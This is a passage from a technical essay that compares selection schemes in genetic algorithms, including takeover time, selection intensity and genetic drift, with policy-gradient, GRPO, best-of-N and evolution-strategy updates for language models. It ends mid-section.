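$$P_{t+1}=P_t^2+2p\,P_t(1-P_t)=2p\,P_t-(2p-1)\,P_t^2 .$$

These equations are the same when $c=2p$. If the better candidate always wins, the tournament is equivalent in expectation to linear ranking with $c=2$. Blickle and Thiele also proved, in a 1995 report, that ranking and two-candidate tournaments produce the same expected fitness distribution after selection. Goldberg and Deb preferred the tournament because it needs no sorting and runs easily on parallel machines.

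### Two complaints about raw fitness

Textbooks and lecture slides, such as *Evolutionary Computing*, give two standard criticisms of proportionate selection. One is that a single outstanding candidate can take over the population before the search has explored much. The other is that selection pressure fades late in a run, when all the candidates have similar fitness.

In an example population of 100, the early case has 99 candidates with a fitness of 1 and one with a fitness of 50. The late case has 99 with a fitness of 100 and one with 101. The table gives the expected number of copies of the better candidate in the next generation.

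| Scheme | Early: 50 against 1 | Late: 101 against 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 33.6 | 1.01 |
| Proportionate, after sigma scaling | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Proportionate, after exponential scaling | 100 | 2.7 |
| Tournaments of two | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tournaments of eight | 7.7 | 7.7 |

In the early case, proportionate selection gives the outstanding candidate a third of the population after one generation and 96% after two. In the late case, the better candidate would need more than 900 generations to take over. With tournaments of two, takeover takes about nine generations in either case.

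Part of the problem is that proportionate selection depends on where zero falls on the fitness scale. Adding 10 to every fitness value in the example with 256 candidates would lengthen the takeover time to about 15,600 generations, even though the differences between candidates would stay the same. Multiplying every value by 10 instead would not change the takeover time.

Selection intensity describes the same problem in one number. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, defines it by the rise in the population's average fitness after selection and uses it to predict how long convergence takes. Under proportionate selection, a population with average fitness $\bar f$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a new average of $\sum f_i^2/\sum f_i = \bar f+\sigma^2/\bar f$, a rise of $\sigma/\bar f$ standard deviations. With an average of 100 and a standard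 deviation of 1, selection raises the average by 0.01. Tournaments of two would raise it by about 0.56, regardless of the average, if fitness were normally distributed.

Practitioners tried to repair proportionate selection by rescaling the fitness values first. Sigma scaling, also known as sigma truncation, subtracts the population's average and adds back a few standard deviations. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, describe the usual form, in which any value that is still zero or negative becomes a small positive number. With two standard deviations, and if no value needs this correction, the expected number of copies is

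$$1+\frac{f_i-\bar f}{2\sigma}.$$

The fraction is half the standardized fitness, and GRPO standardizes rewards in the same way. Standardizing removes the scale's zero point and unit, so the early and late cases both give 6.0 copies. Unlike a tournament, sigma scaling still depends on how far apart the other candidates are.

Exponential scaling replaces $f$ with $e^f$, or with $e^{f/\tau}$ for a chosen scale $\tau$. Adding a constant to all the fitness values then has no effect, and the ratio between two candidates' scaled values depends on the gap in their fitness. This restores some pressure in the late case, but in the early case a gap of 49 leaves the other candidates practically no chance of being selected. The pressure in both cases depends on $\tau$. Goldberg had proposed a tournament that produces this kind of distribution, and Goldberg and Deb suggest combining it with a schedule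 that starts with weak pressure and gradually increases it, as in simulated annealing.

Rank selection ignores the size of fitness differences. According to the manual page for Watchmaker's *Rank Selection*, the selection probabilities are the same whether the fittest candidate is ten times fitter than the next or 0.001% fitter. Also according to the page, ranking weakens selection pressure early in a run and strengthens it later. MathWorks' genetic algorithm software uses rank-based scaling by default. Goldberg and Deb list even, controllable pressure among ranking's advantages, but they write that a general answer to how one should select "remains elusive".

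### When the population converges too early

Fast takeover helps only if the best candidate so far is close to the best one possible. Suppose fitness is a sum of contributions from separate bits, and the right value adds 100 for one bit and 1 for another. Early in the search, a candidate with the important bit right will beat most others even if its minor bit is wrong. If its descendants fill the population within a few generations, the wrong value of the minor bit spreads with them, and the right value may disappear.

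This is premature convergence. Recombination can't restore the missing value because no parent carries it, so only mutation can. For a single bit, this doesn't take long. But some bits help only when several are right together, and Goldberg and Deb point out that the waiting time then grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Genitor is their main example of strong pressure. The best candidate never dies before it has filled the population, and while it is rare, each birth copies it with probability $c$ times its share. Over the $n$ births of a generation, its share therefore grows by a factor of

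$$\left(1+\frac{c}{n}\right)^n\approx e^{c}.$$

With $c=1$, every candidate is equally likely to become a parent, but the factor is still $e$, about 2.7. All of that selection pressure comes from deleting the worst candidate at each step. With $c=2$, the factor is $e^2$, about 7.4, close to that of tournaments of seven or eight candidates.

Growth this fast is useful because recombination and mutation break up good combinations of bits, and a combination spreads only if selection multiplies it faster than these operators destroy it. A growth factor of 2 can make up for losing half the copies in each generation, and a factor of 7.4 for losing 86%. Whitley had reported good results with Genitor, and Goldberg and Deb argue that the growth factor alone can explain them, without any special benefit from overlapping generations. They also suspect that Whitley turned to large populations and to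 several populations side by side because of premature convergence. They did not run the controlled comparison that would settle either point.

Whitley's title called rank-based selection best, and the PyPop7 documentation page *GENetic ImplemenTOR (GENITOR)* quotes the reason: "Selective pressure and population diversity should be controlled as directly as possible." Three decades later, Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021) argued instead for *inverse* rank-based selection in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*. Their algorithm picks a parent, flips each of its bits with a small probability, adds the result to the population and deletes the worst member. The test function has two equally high peaks, at the all-ones and all-zeros strings, and the task is to find both.

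Corus and colleagues prove that when every candidate has the same chance to be a parent, the algorithm almost certainly needs time exponential in the length of the string, even if the population is increased to any polynomial size. Descendants of one side take over soon after the start, long before the search gets near either peak. So the pressure that Goldberg and Deb found in Genitor without any bias among parents is enough to ruin this search. But if the algorithm always picks the *worst* candidate as the parent, it finds both peaks efficiently, provided that the population is somewhat larger than the string is long.

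Always choosing the worst candidate means that one stuck on a low peak keeps getting chosen. Corus and colleagues therefore recommend small tournaments in which the loser reproduces. On two standard problems, logical satisfiability and packing a knapsack under several limits, these tournaments found better solutions more often than uniform choice of parents. On satisfiability, however, independent single-candidate searches beat all the population methods. Weak selection pressure is a remedy for populations that converge too early, and some problems don't need a population. Other remedies leave the pressure unchanged and penalize candidates for resembling one another.

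Takeover time doesn't account for mutation or recombination, so a short takeover time doesn't mean the algorithm finds a good solution quickly. Goldberg and Deb stress that a real search must still assemble the best solution from parts scattered over different candidates, and that judging the parts is noisy. They recommend takeover time as a rough guide to how long a run can continue before mutation becomes the main source of new candidates.

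### Chance in finite populations

The takeover formulas describe averages, but in a real population candidates also gain and lose copies by chance. In tournaments of two with random entrants, the best candidate gets two copies on average, but it has a probability of about $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of getting none and disappearing in the first generation. Many algorithms prevent this with elitism, which protects the best candidate from deletion.

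Blickle and Thiele defined the loss of diversity as the share of candidates that leave no copy in a round of selection, and estimated it at 25% for tournaments of two. Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, simulated such tournaments and found a loss of around 43% in all but very small populations. The calculation is short. A candidate that is fitter than a fraction $x$ of the population expects $2x$ copies, and in a large population it gets none with probability $e^{-2x}$. Averaging over the population gives

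$$\int_0^1 e^{-2x}\,dx=\tfrac12\,(1-e^{-2})\approx 0.43 .$$

Even without selection, when each parent is drawn at random, the loss is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Choosing the better of two candidates adds only about six percentage points. Tournaments of eight raise the loss to about 70%.

The estimate of 25% is right for stochastic universal sampling, which spins a roulette wheel once and reads off $n$ evenly spaced pointers. A candidate with 1.6 expected copies then gets one or two, and only candidates with less than one expected copy can disappear. Under linear ranking with $c=2$, this loses exactly a quarter of the population. Roulette-wheel sampling instead makes $n$ independent draws, so a candidate with one expected copy may get none or four. Two algorithms with the same expected numbers of copies can therefore lose very different amounts of variety.

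Gulayeva and colleagues measured this effect over whole runs. They gave every candidate the same fitness, switched off mutation and recombination so that only genetic drift could cause convergence, and counted the generations until all the candidates were identical. They ran each combination of scheme and settings 100 times, for up to 100,000 generations. Proportionate selection with roulette sampling took an average of 205 generations with a population of 100, 394 with 200, and 818 with 400, which is about twice the population size. With stochastic universal sampling, no run converged, because each candidate's expected number of copies was exactly one, and the method always produced that number.

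Goldberg and Deb checked their equations for proportionate selection against simulations that used stochastic universal sampling. With roulette sampling, drift alone would make a population of 256 uniform in roughly 500 generations, far fewer than 1,419, so a scheme with little selection pressure does not necessarily preserve variety. Chance would often decide which of the top few candidates won, well before their small differences in fitness could.

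Two schemes with the same selection pressure can still differ in noise. In a population of 300, linear ranking with $c=2$ took 1,195 generations to converge by drift under stochastic universal sampling and 448 under roulette sampling. Drift also depends on how tournaments draw their entrants. In a population of 100 with ten-bit strings, tournaments of two took 396 generations to converge when every candidate entered exactly twice, compared with 175 for proportionate selection with roulette sampling. When tournaments drew their entrants independently, tournament size did not affect drift, because the winner among equally fit candidates is random.

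In steady-state algorithms, the rule for deleting candidates also adds noise. Rudolph's *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* analyzes a rule that copies the better of two random candidates over a random third. Under this rule, the best candidate dies out in almost half of all runs. Deleting the worst candidate instead prevents this. Smith and Vavak's *Replacement Strategies in Steady State Genetic Algorithms* simulates a rule that deletes the oldest candidate, with 100 candidates and tournaments of two. The best candidate took over in 91.6% of runs if it started as the youngest, but in 51.1% if it started at a random age.

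Rudolph also argues that takeover time is a poor basis for choosing a scheme, even among those that never lose the best candidate. In his one-at-a-time tournaments, candidates other than the best make up half of the population on average over the time before takeover, regardless of tournament size. If the better of two random candidates replaces the worst in the population, takeover is about twice as fast as with tournaments of two, yet by his formula the other candidates make up about 77% of a population of 100 on average. The faster scheme therefore leaves more material for new combinations, though Rudolph cautions that this share is only a loose measure of diversity.

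Ranking also loses candidates in a way that selection on raw fitness does not. It requires an order even when all the candidates are equally good, so the algorithm breaks ties at random, and the candidates at the top of this arbitrary order still get more copies than the rest. How many disappear depends on how steeply the number of copies falls with rank. Gulayeva and colleagues calculate that in a population of 100 equally fit candidates, exponential ranking with a factor of 0.809 between neighbouring ranks lets only 19% reproduce in a generation, even under stochastic universal sampling. Proportionate selection with the same sampling would keep all of them.

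## Policy updates as selection

The probabilities a policy assigns to its responses correspond to the shares of different types in a population. If training changes these probabilities by the rules of selection, the takeover formulas for genetic algorithms also predict how fast the policy concentrates on its best response. Some training methods follow these rules exactly, but the ordinary policy gradient only approximates them, because under it a response's growth rate depends on its probability as well as its reward.

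### Two flows

Take a single prompt with a finite list of responses. Response $i$ has the reward $r_i$ and the probability $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The numbers $z_i$, known as logits, are the adjustable parameters, and the formula that turns them into probabilities is the softmax. With $\bar r$ for the expected reward and $A_i=r_i-\bar r$ for the advantage, the ordinary gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,A_i .$$

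*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves this in a few lines. The factor $p_i$ appears because changing the logit of a rare response hardly moves any probability, so it hardly moves the expected reward either. Many small steps along this gradient amount to a continuous flow, in which each logit changes at the rate $\eta p_iA_i$ and the probabilities change at the rate

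$$\dot p_i=\eta\,p_i\Big(p_iA_i-\sum_j p_j^2A_j\Big).$$

The natural gradient measures the length of a step differently. It looks for the largest gain in reward for a given change in the distribution, measured by KL divergence, instead of a given change in the logits. To compute it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each parameter affects the distribution. For a softmax, the ordinary gradient is this same matrix times the vector of rewards, so the matrix cancels. Each logit then changes at the rate $\eta r_i$, up to a constant shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities. The result is

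$$\dot p_i=\eta\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection without mutation or chance. The odds of one response over another change at a rate set by the difference in their rewards, whether the responses are common or rare. The ordinary gradient raises the logit of a response with a probability of 0.001 at a thousandth of that rate.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how this extra factor slows adaptation in a repeated game of matching pennies. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner wins by matching, and also has a third action that always loses. After every round it receives the payoff that each action would have earned, so it has full information. But by the time the opponent switches, the ordinary gradient has made tails so rare that its probability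 recovers very slowly. The learner's shortfall against the best fixed action grows in proportion to the length of the game, whereas the shortfall stays constant with Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the ordinary flow for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They describe the policy by a single logit and write $p$ for the probability of a wrong answer. With a perfect verifier, the ordinary gradient contributes the factor $[p(1-p)]^2$, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves

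$$\dot p=-\eta\,p^{3/2}(1-p)^{3/2}.$$

Progress is fastest when the policy gets half its answers right. Late in training, the error falls as $4/(\eta^2t^2)$, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much training. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the error would fall more slowly, as $1/(\eta t)$. Under the plain replicator equation, it would fall exponentially.

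Rad and colleagues liken GRPO to natural selection, but their derivation yields the replicator equation only for a different update. Each step of that update maximizes the expected advantage minus a KL penalty for leaving the previous policy, whereas the usual KL penalty in fine-tuning is for leaving a fixed model. The choice of flow also changes what happens to equally good answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use a replicator flow and find that GRPO preserves the proportions among correct answers, while in Rad and colleagues' flow the most common correct answer comes to dominate.

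### Takeover time of a policy

The new calculations below, which are not published results, show how long a policy takes to go from rarely producing its best response to producing almost nothing else. They assume two types of response with a reward gap of $\Delta$. The better type starts with a probability of 1/256 and counts as having taken over when it reaches 255/256, as in the genetic algorithm with 256 candidates. Setting $\eta=1$ measures time in units of $1/\eta$ steps, so at a step size of 0.01, a time of 11 means 1,100 steps.

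Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of the better type rise at the constant rate $\Delta$. They have to go from $-\ln 255$ to $\ln 255$, which takes

$$T=\frac{2\ln 255}{\Delta}.$$

This is about 11 for a gap of 1 and 1,108 for a gap of 0.01. Now divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With only two reward values, $\sigma=\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the probability of the better type. The gap cancels:

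$$\dot p=\frac{\Delta\,p(1-p)}{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)},\qquad T=\pi-4\arcsin\tfrac1{16}\approx 2.9 .$$

The time is 2.9 for every gap, however small. The ordinary gradient with a single logit is slower but follows the same pattern. Its time is $532/\Delta$ without the division and about 64 with it.

Under the replicator equation, mean fitness (here the average reward) rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, a result known as Fisher's theorem (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019, *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*). Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ changes this rate from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma$, so the average reward rises by one standard deviation per unit of time. Tournament selection has a similar effect in a genetic algorithm.

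The figure of 2.9 assumes very large groups, whose standard deviation matches the policy's. A small group usually contains no copy of a rare response and then teaches the policy nothing about it. In groups of two, the responses differ in type with probability $2p(1-p)$, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The average natural-gradient update is then

$$\dot p=p(1-p),$$

and the takeover time is $2\ln255$, about 11.1, again for every gap. It falls to 6.6 in groups of four and 4.8 in groups of eight. A tournament of two also increases the best candidate's share by $p(1-p)$ on average in each generation. So with pairs and the natural gradient, GRPO is a tournament of two carried out in small steps. The genetic algorithm needs 10.5 generations instead of 11.1 because it takes each step at full size.

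In practice, the gap between two types is rarely the only reason that rewards differ. Suppose each reward also contains random variation with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ that has nothing to do with the type. The variances add up, and in very large groups the log-odds rise at the rate

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^2p(1-p)+\sigma_0^2}} .$$

| Gap $\Delta$ | No normalization | Divided by $\sigma$, no other variation | Divided by $\sigma$, with $\sigma_0=0.1$ |
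|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| 0.01 | 1,108 | 2.9 | 111 |

The gap matters again in the last column. Once $\sigma_0$ is much larger than $\Delta$, the takeover time is about $11.1\,\sigma_0/\Delta$, so the speed depends on the ratio of signal to noise. For small gaps, dividing by $\sigma$ only multiplies the step size by $1/\sigma_0$, which is ten here. The gap cancels completely only if the reward depends on the type alone, which is common with verifiers and rare with reward models. If the other variation comes from lasting features of the responses, such as length, rather than fresh noise, the policy will also learn those features.

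### Best-of-s training is tournament selection

One way to fine-tune a model is to sample $s$ responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, and train the policy to imitate those responses. If the policy imitates them perfectly, its new distribution is that of the best of $s$ samples from the old one, so each round is a tournament with $s$ entrants. After $t$ rounds, the probability of producing a response worse than the best falls from $Q$ to $Q^{s^t}$, as in the genetic algorithm.

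*BOND* (2024), a method for training a policy to match its own best-of-$N$ distribution, relies on the same fact. Taking the best of $N$ samples from a best-of-$N$ policy is equivalent to taking the best of $N^2$ from the original, and $M$ rounds are equivalent to taking the best of $N^M$. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024. The takeover times for tournaments also apply, with rounds in place of generations. *BOND* warns that too large an $N$ eventually leads to over-optimization of the reward, and recommends repeated rounds with a small $N$. But because the rounds compound, a small $N$ only delays over-optimization unless training stops or something else constrains the policy.

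Best-of-$N$ training also matches tournament selection for responses below the top. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the weight a response gets when reinforcement learning maximizes the reward of the best of $N$ samples. The weight is $Nq^{N-1}$, where $q$ is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. With $N=8$, the best response has a weight of 8, one at the 90th percentile 3.8, and one at the median 0.06. In a large population, tournaments of eight give candidates at those ranks the same numbers of copies on average.

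### The KL-penalized optimum is proportionate selection

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. One generation of proportionate selection with a fitness of $e^{r/\beta}$ turns the reference model into this policy. This fitness is the exponential scaling used in genetic algorithms, with $\beta$ as the scale $\tau$. Selection over $k$ generations, each with a fitness of $e^{r/(k\beta)}$, produces the same policy.

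The replicator equation leads there too. Otwinowski and LaMont give its solution, which in the notation used here is

$$p_i(t)=\frac{p_i(0)\,e^{\eta t r_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{\eta t r_j}} .$$

Following the natural gradient without any penalty and stopping at time $t$ therefore produces the same policy as the penalized optimum for $\beta=1/(\eta t)$. The value $\beta=0.04$ corresponds to stopping after 25 units of time. The policy needs 11 units to concentrate on a response that leads by 1, but 1,108 units if the lead is 0.01, so the penalty stops it from concentrating on a response with a trivial lead. The equivalence does not hold if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation at every step, because the divisor changes as the policy does.

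### Replacing rewards with quantiles

Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, built a whole family of algorithms from the natural gradient and ranks. Information-Geometric Optimization (IGO) works on any distribution with adjustable parameters, including a policy. In each step it:

1. draws $N$ samples from the current distribution and sorts them from best to worst;
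2. gives the sample in place $i$ the weight $w\big((i-\tfrac12)/N\big)/N$, where $w$ is a fixed function that never increases from the best rank to the worst, and averages the weights of tied samples;
3. moves the parameters along the natural gradient of the samples' log-probabilities, multiplied by these weights.

With many samples, the weight of a response depends only on its quantile, the probability that a fresh sample from the current distribution scores higher. IGO replaces the reward with a function of this quantile. The algorithm must hold that function fixed while it computes the gradient. If the function changed with the distribution, a response that was exceptional before an improvement would be ordinary after it, so the average weight would stay constant and the gradient would be zero.

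Ollivier and colleagues call $w$ the selection scheme. If the parameters are the response probabilities themselves and the weights average one, a step of size $\delta$ keeps a fraction $1-\delta$ of the old distribution and fills the rest by selection. This is truncation selection if $w$ is $1/T$ for the best fraction $T$ and zero otherwise, and tournament selection with $s$ entrants if $w(q)=s(1-q)^{s-1}$. A step of size 1 replaces the whole population, as a genetic algorithm does.

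IGO uses only reward quantiles, so a strictly increasing transformation of the reward, such as replacing $r$ with $r^3$ or $e^r$, leaves every step the same. A reward model that ranks outputs correctly but badly distorts the scale would therefore train the same policy as a perfect one.

IGO also guarantees that the median reward never falls if $w$ rewards the best half of the samples equally, at least for infinitely small steps and unlimited samples. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2013) extends this to steps of any size up to 1 for a class of distributions called exponential families, still with very large samples. The average reward also rises when every response has its own parameter, because better responses get higher weights. But when responses share parameters, as in a language model, the average can fall while the median rises.

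The natural gradient also helps preserve diversity. Ollivier and colleagues prove that when the search starts from a uniform distribution, the early part of its path loses as little entropy as possible for the improvement it makes. They caution that this holds step by step and doesn't guarantee the most diverse result at the end of a run.

IGO explains why rank can replace fitness in evolution strategies, a substitution practitioners were already making. These search methods sample parameter vectors from a distribution, usually a Gaussian, and shift the distribution toward the better ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) derives its updates from expected fitness, then replaces the fitness values with numbers that depend only on rank. It reports that the exact numbers were not crucial to performance as long as they respected the order. Ollivier and colleagues show that with many samples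 such an algorithm follows the gradient of the quantile objective, so the replacement does more than improve stability.

This kind of replacement is called fitness shaping. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes two common forms, ranks rescaled to between about −0.5 and 0.5 and the standardization that GRPO uses. *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) argues that fitness shaping can greatly speed up replicator dynamics, which otherwise converge slowly. It also describes the slower version as a useful compromise between exploring and exploiting. The difference between 1,108 and 2.9 in the example above shows how large the speed-up can be.

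### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, evolution strategies seemed hopeless for language models because they search the space of parameters directly, and a language model has billions of them. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made them work with only 30 candidates per step. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. Each candidate is a copy of the model with small random noise added to all its parameters. The algorithm scores every copy on the training task, standardizes the 30 scores, and adds up the noise vectors with these standardized scores as weights:

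$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n .$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is its standardized score, $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The copies always choose their most probable token, so differences in score come from the parameters, not from sampling. Qiu and colleagues left out ranks to keep the method simple. The signal is as relative as GRPO's, but it compares whole models instead of responses to one prompt.

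Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies scored higher than PPO and GRPO on all seven models tested. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). They used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO scored higher. The table shows Countdown accuracy for the two models that both studies used. Qiu and colleagues tested two group sizes for GRPO, and the table gives the better result.

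| Model | Qiu and colleagues: GRPO | Qiu and colleagues: evolution strategies | Abdi and colleagues: GRPO | Abdi and colleagues: evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, the two studies report nearly the same results for evolution strategies, but GRPO does more than twice as well in the second. A weak GRPO baseline could therefore explain much of the advantage that evolution strategies had in the first study. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer 4-billion-parameter model and found evolution strategies slightly ahead on all four tasks after 300 steps, for example 74.0% against 68.8% in mathematics. The two methods seem to reach similar accuracy when both are well tuned.

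Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in sequence, with 100 steps per task, and found that evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Most parameters hardly affect the task, so the weighted noise moves them in a random walk. The squared distance they travel grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of steps, and shrinks with more candidates.

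This wandering may damage other abilities. In the same runs, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But instruction following rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense keep falling long after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, which they attribute to the large, dense parameter changes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports broader reasoning coverage with evolution strategies than with GRPO, cautions that no one has shown that the distance travelled generally predicts forgetting, let alone causes it.

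The 30 scores serve only to estimate a direction. No copy survives a step or has offspring, so despite the name, this isn't selection in the sense of takeover time. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) describes runs in which every noisy copy scores worse than the model it came from, yet the model keeps improving. Picking the best copy would make such a model worse at every step. Averaging works because the noise lowers every copy's score, but the differences between the scores still indicate a useful direction.

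Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources the noise requires. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), EGGROLL builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, and even the thinnest possible version keeps nearly all the sampling efficiency of full noise for wide matrices.

### Where the comparison fails

The two flows treat each prompt as a separate population. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one prompt also changes the responses to others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled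 B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning only to prompts labeled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on prompts labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, although both sets had the same questions.

Refusing on B earned no reward in training, but it spread because it came with a trait that was rewarded. In a genetic algorithm, an incorrect bit that matters little can spread in the same way, alongside a correct bit that matters more. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the process with the ordinary flow, but the types in their equation are whole characters, and each character's fitness is its average reward over the training prompts. The selection equations can still apply if one knows what the competing types are, but that is hard to know in advance in a model that nobody has built to contain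 two characters.

Policy updates also have no equivalent of recombination. Otwinowski and LaMont argue that recombination produces good new candidates much more efficiently than mutation, because random changes rarely fit the shape of the problem. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a type of solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A real language model is less limited, because it never gives a response exactly zero probability, and reinforcing a useful step in one solution can make that step more likely in solutions the model has never sampled. The takeover formulas describe how quickly known responses displace one another, but they don't predict whether the policy will find better ones.

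Step size also affects how much chance influences a policy. Rad and colleagues compare the randomness from sampling only $G$ responses to genetic drift. But a genetic algorithm replaces its whole population in each generation, while a policy moves a small distance and then samples again. By a rough calculation using the replicator flow and advantages of about 1, chance affects a policy with step size $\eta$ as it would a population of $G/\eta$ candidates. With groups of eight and a step size of 0.01, the equivalent population is 800 rather than eight.

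The flows leave out clipping. Rad and colleagues show that it doesn't change the average path when steps are small compared with the clipping threshold. With larger steps, it limits how fast a response's probability can grow. If the threshold is 20%, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20% within a batch. A response that differs from the alternatives in a single token then needs roughly 27 batches to go from a probability of 1/256 to one half, compared with about seven and a half generations in tournaments of two. The probability of a response that differs in several tokens can grow faster, because each token has its own limit.

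Finally, the KL penalty can prevent a takeover. Rad and colleagues prove that any positive penalty gives their two-class flow a single equilibrium, in which both classes keep a positive probability. Under the replicator flow, the penalty changes the growth rate of the log-odds $L$ from $\Delta$ to $\Delta-\beta(L-L_{\text{ref}})$, where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is their value in the reference model. With $\beta=0.04$ and a gap of 1, the better response still takes over, after 14.6 units of time instead of 11.1. With a gap of 0.01, its probability rises from 0.4% to 0.5% and stops. Dividing by the standard deviation lets the better response take over even when the gap is small, as Vojnovic and Yun's stationary policies show.

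## Which prompts receive the pressure when rewards are divided by their spread

All the prompts in a training batch change the same parameters, so a prompt that produces larger updates has more influence on the policy. With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves the average direction of each prompt's update unchanged but changes its size relative to the other prompts' updates.

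### From success rate to push

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, and the group is so large that a fraction $p$ of its responses are right. The mean reward is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the standardized advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

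In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) use these formulas to explain a pattern they saw in training. As the policy masters a prompt, the advantages of its correct responses shrink toward zero, while the rare failures get large negative advantages. In a group of eight with seven correct responses, each correct one gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

To find the average update, write $\bar s_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ for the average gradients of the log-probability over right and wrong responses. Right responses make up a share $p$ of the group and wrong ones a share $1-p$. Multiplying by the advantages and adding gives

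$$p(1-p)\,(\bar s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}})\ \text{ without the division},\qquad \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}})\ \text{ with it}.$$

The difference in brackets is the direction of the update, and the factor in front is the push. The table gives the push as a percentage of its value at $p=0.5$.

| Success probability | Mean-centring only | Divided by the standard deviation |
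|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 20% |

When rewards are not divided by their spread, a prompt that the policy solves half the time exerts 5.3 times as much pressure on the policy as one it solves 5% of the time. Dividing by the spread lowers this ratio to 2.3. Very easy and very hard prompts gain relative weight, but prompts of medium difficulty still exert the most pressure.

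Bay and Yearick (2026) prove an exact version for groups of any size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The GRPO update is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong responses. Without division by $\sigma$, the factor is $\sigma^2$. In their account, GRPO divides by $\sigma$, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which $\sigma$ is zero.

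This is a useful way to compare the algorithms, but it covers only part of each. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and applies to the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect. The size of an update also depends on how far apart the two average gradients are, which can vary between prompts.

The weights also determine what training maximizes across prompts. With mean-centring alone, training maximizes the sum of the success probabilities. When rewards are also divided by their spread and groups are very large, it maximizes the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is a prompt's success probability, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. On this scale, raising a success rate from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, counts 1.9 times as much as raising one from 50% to 55%.

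### Silent groups weaken the effect

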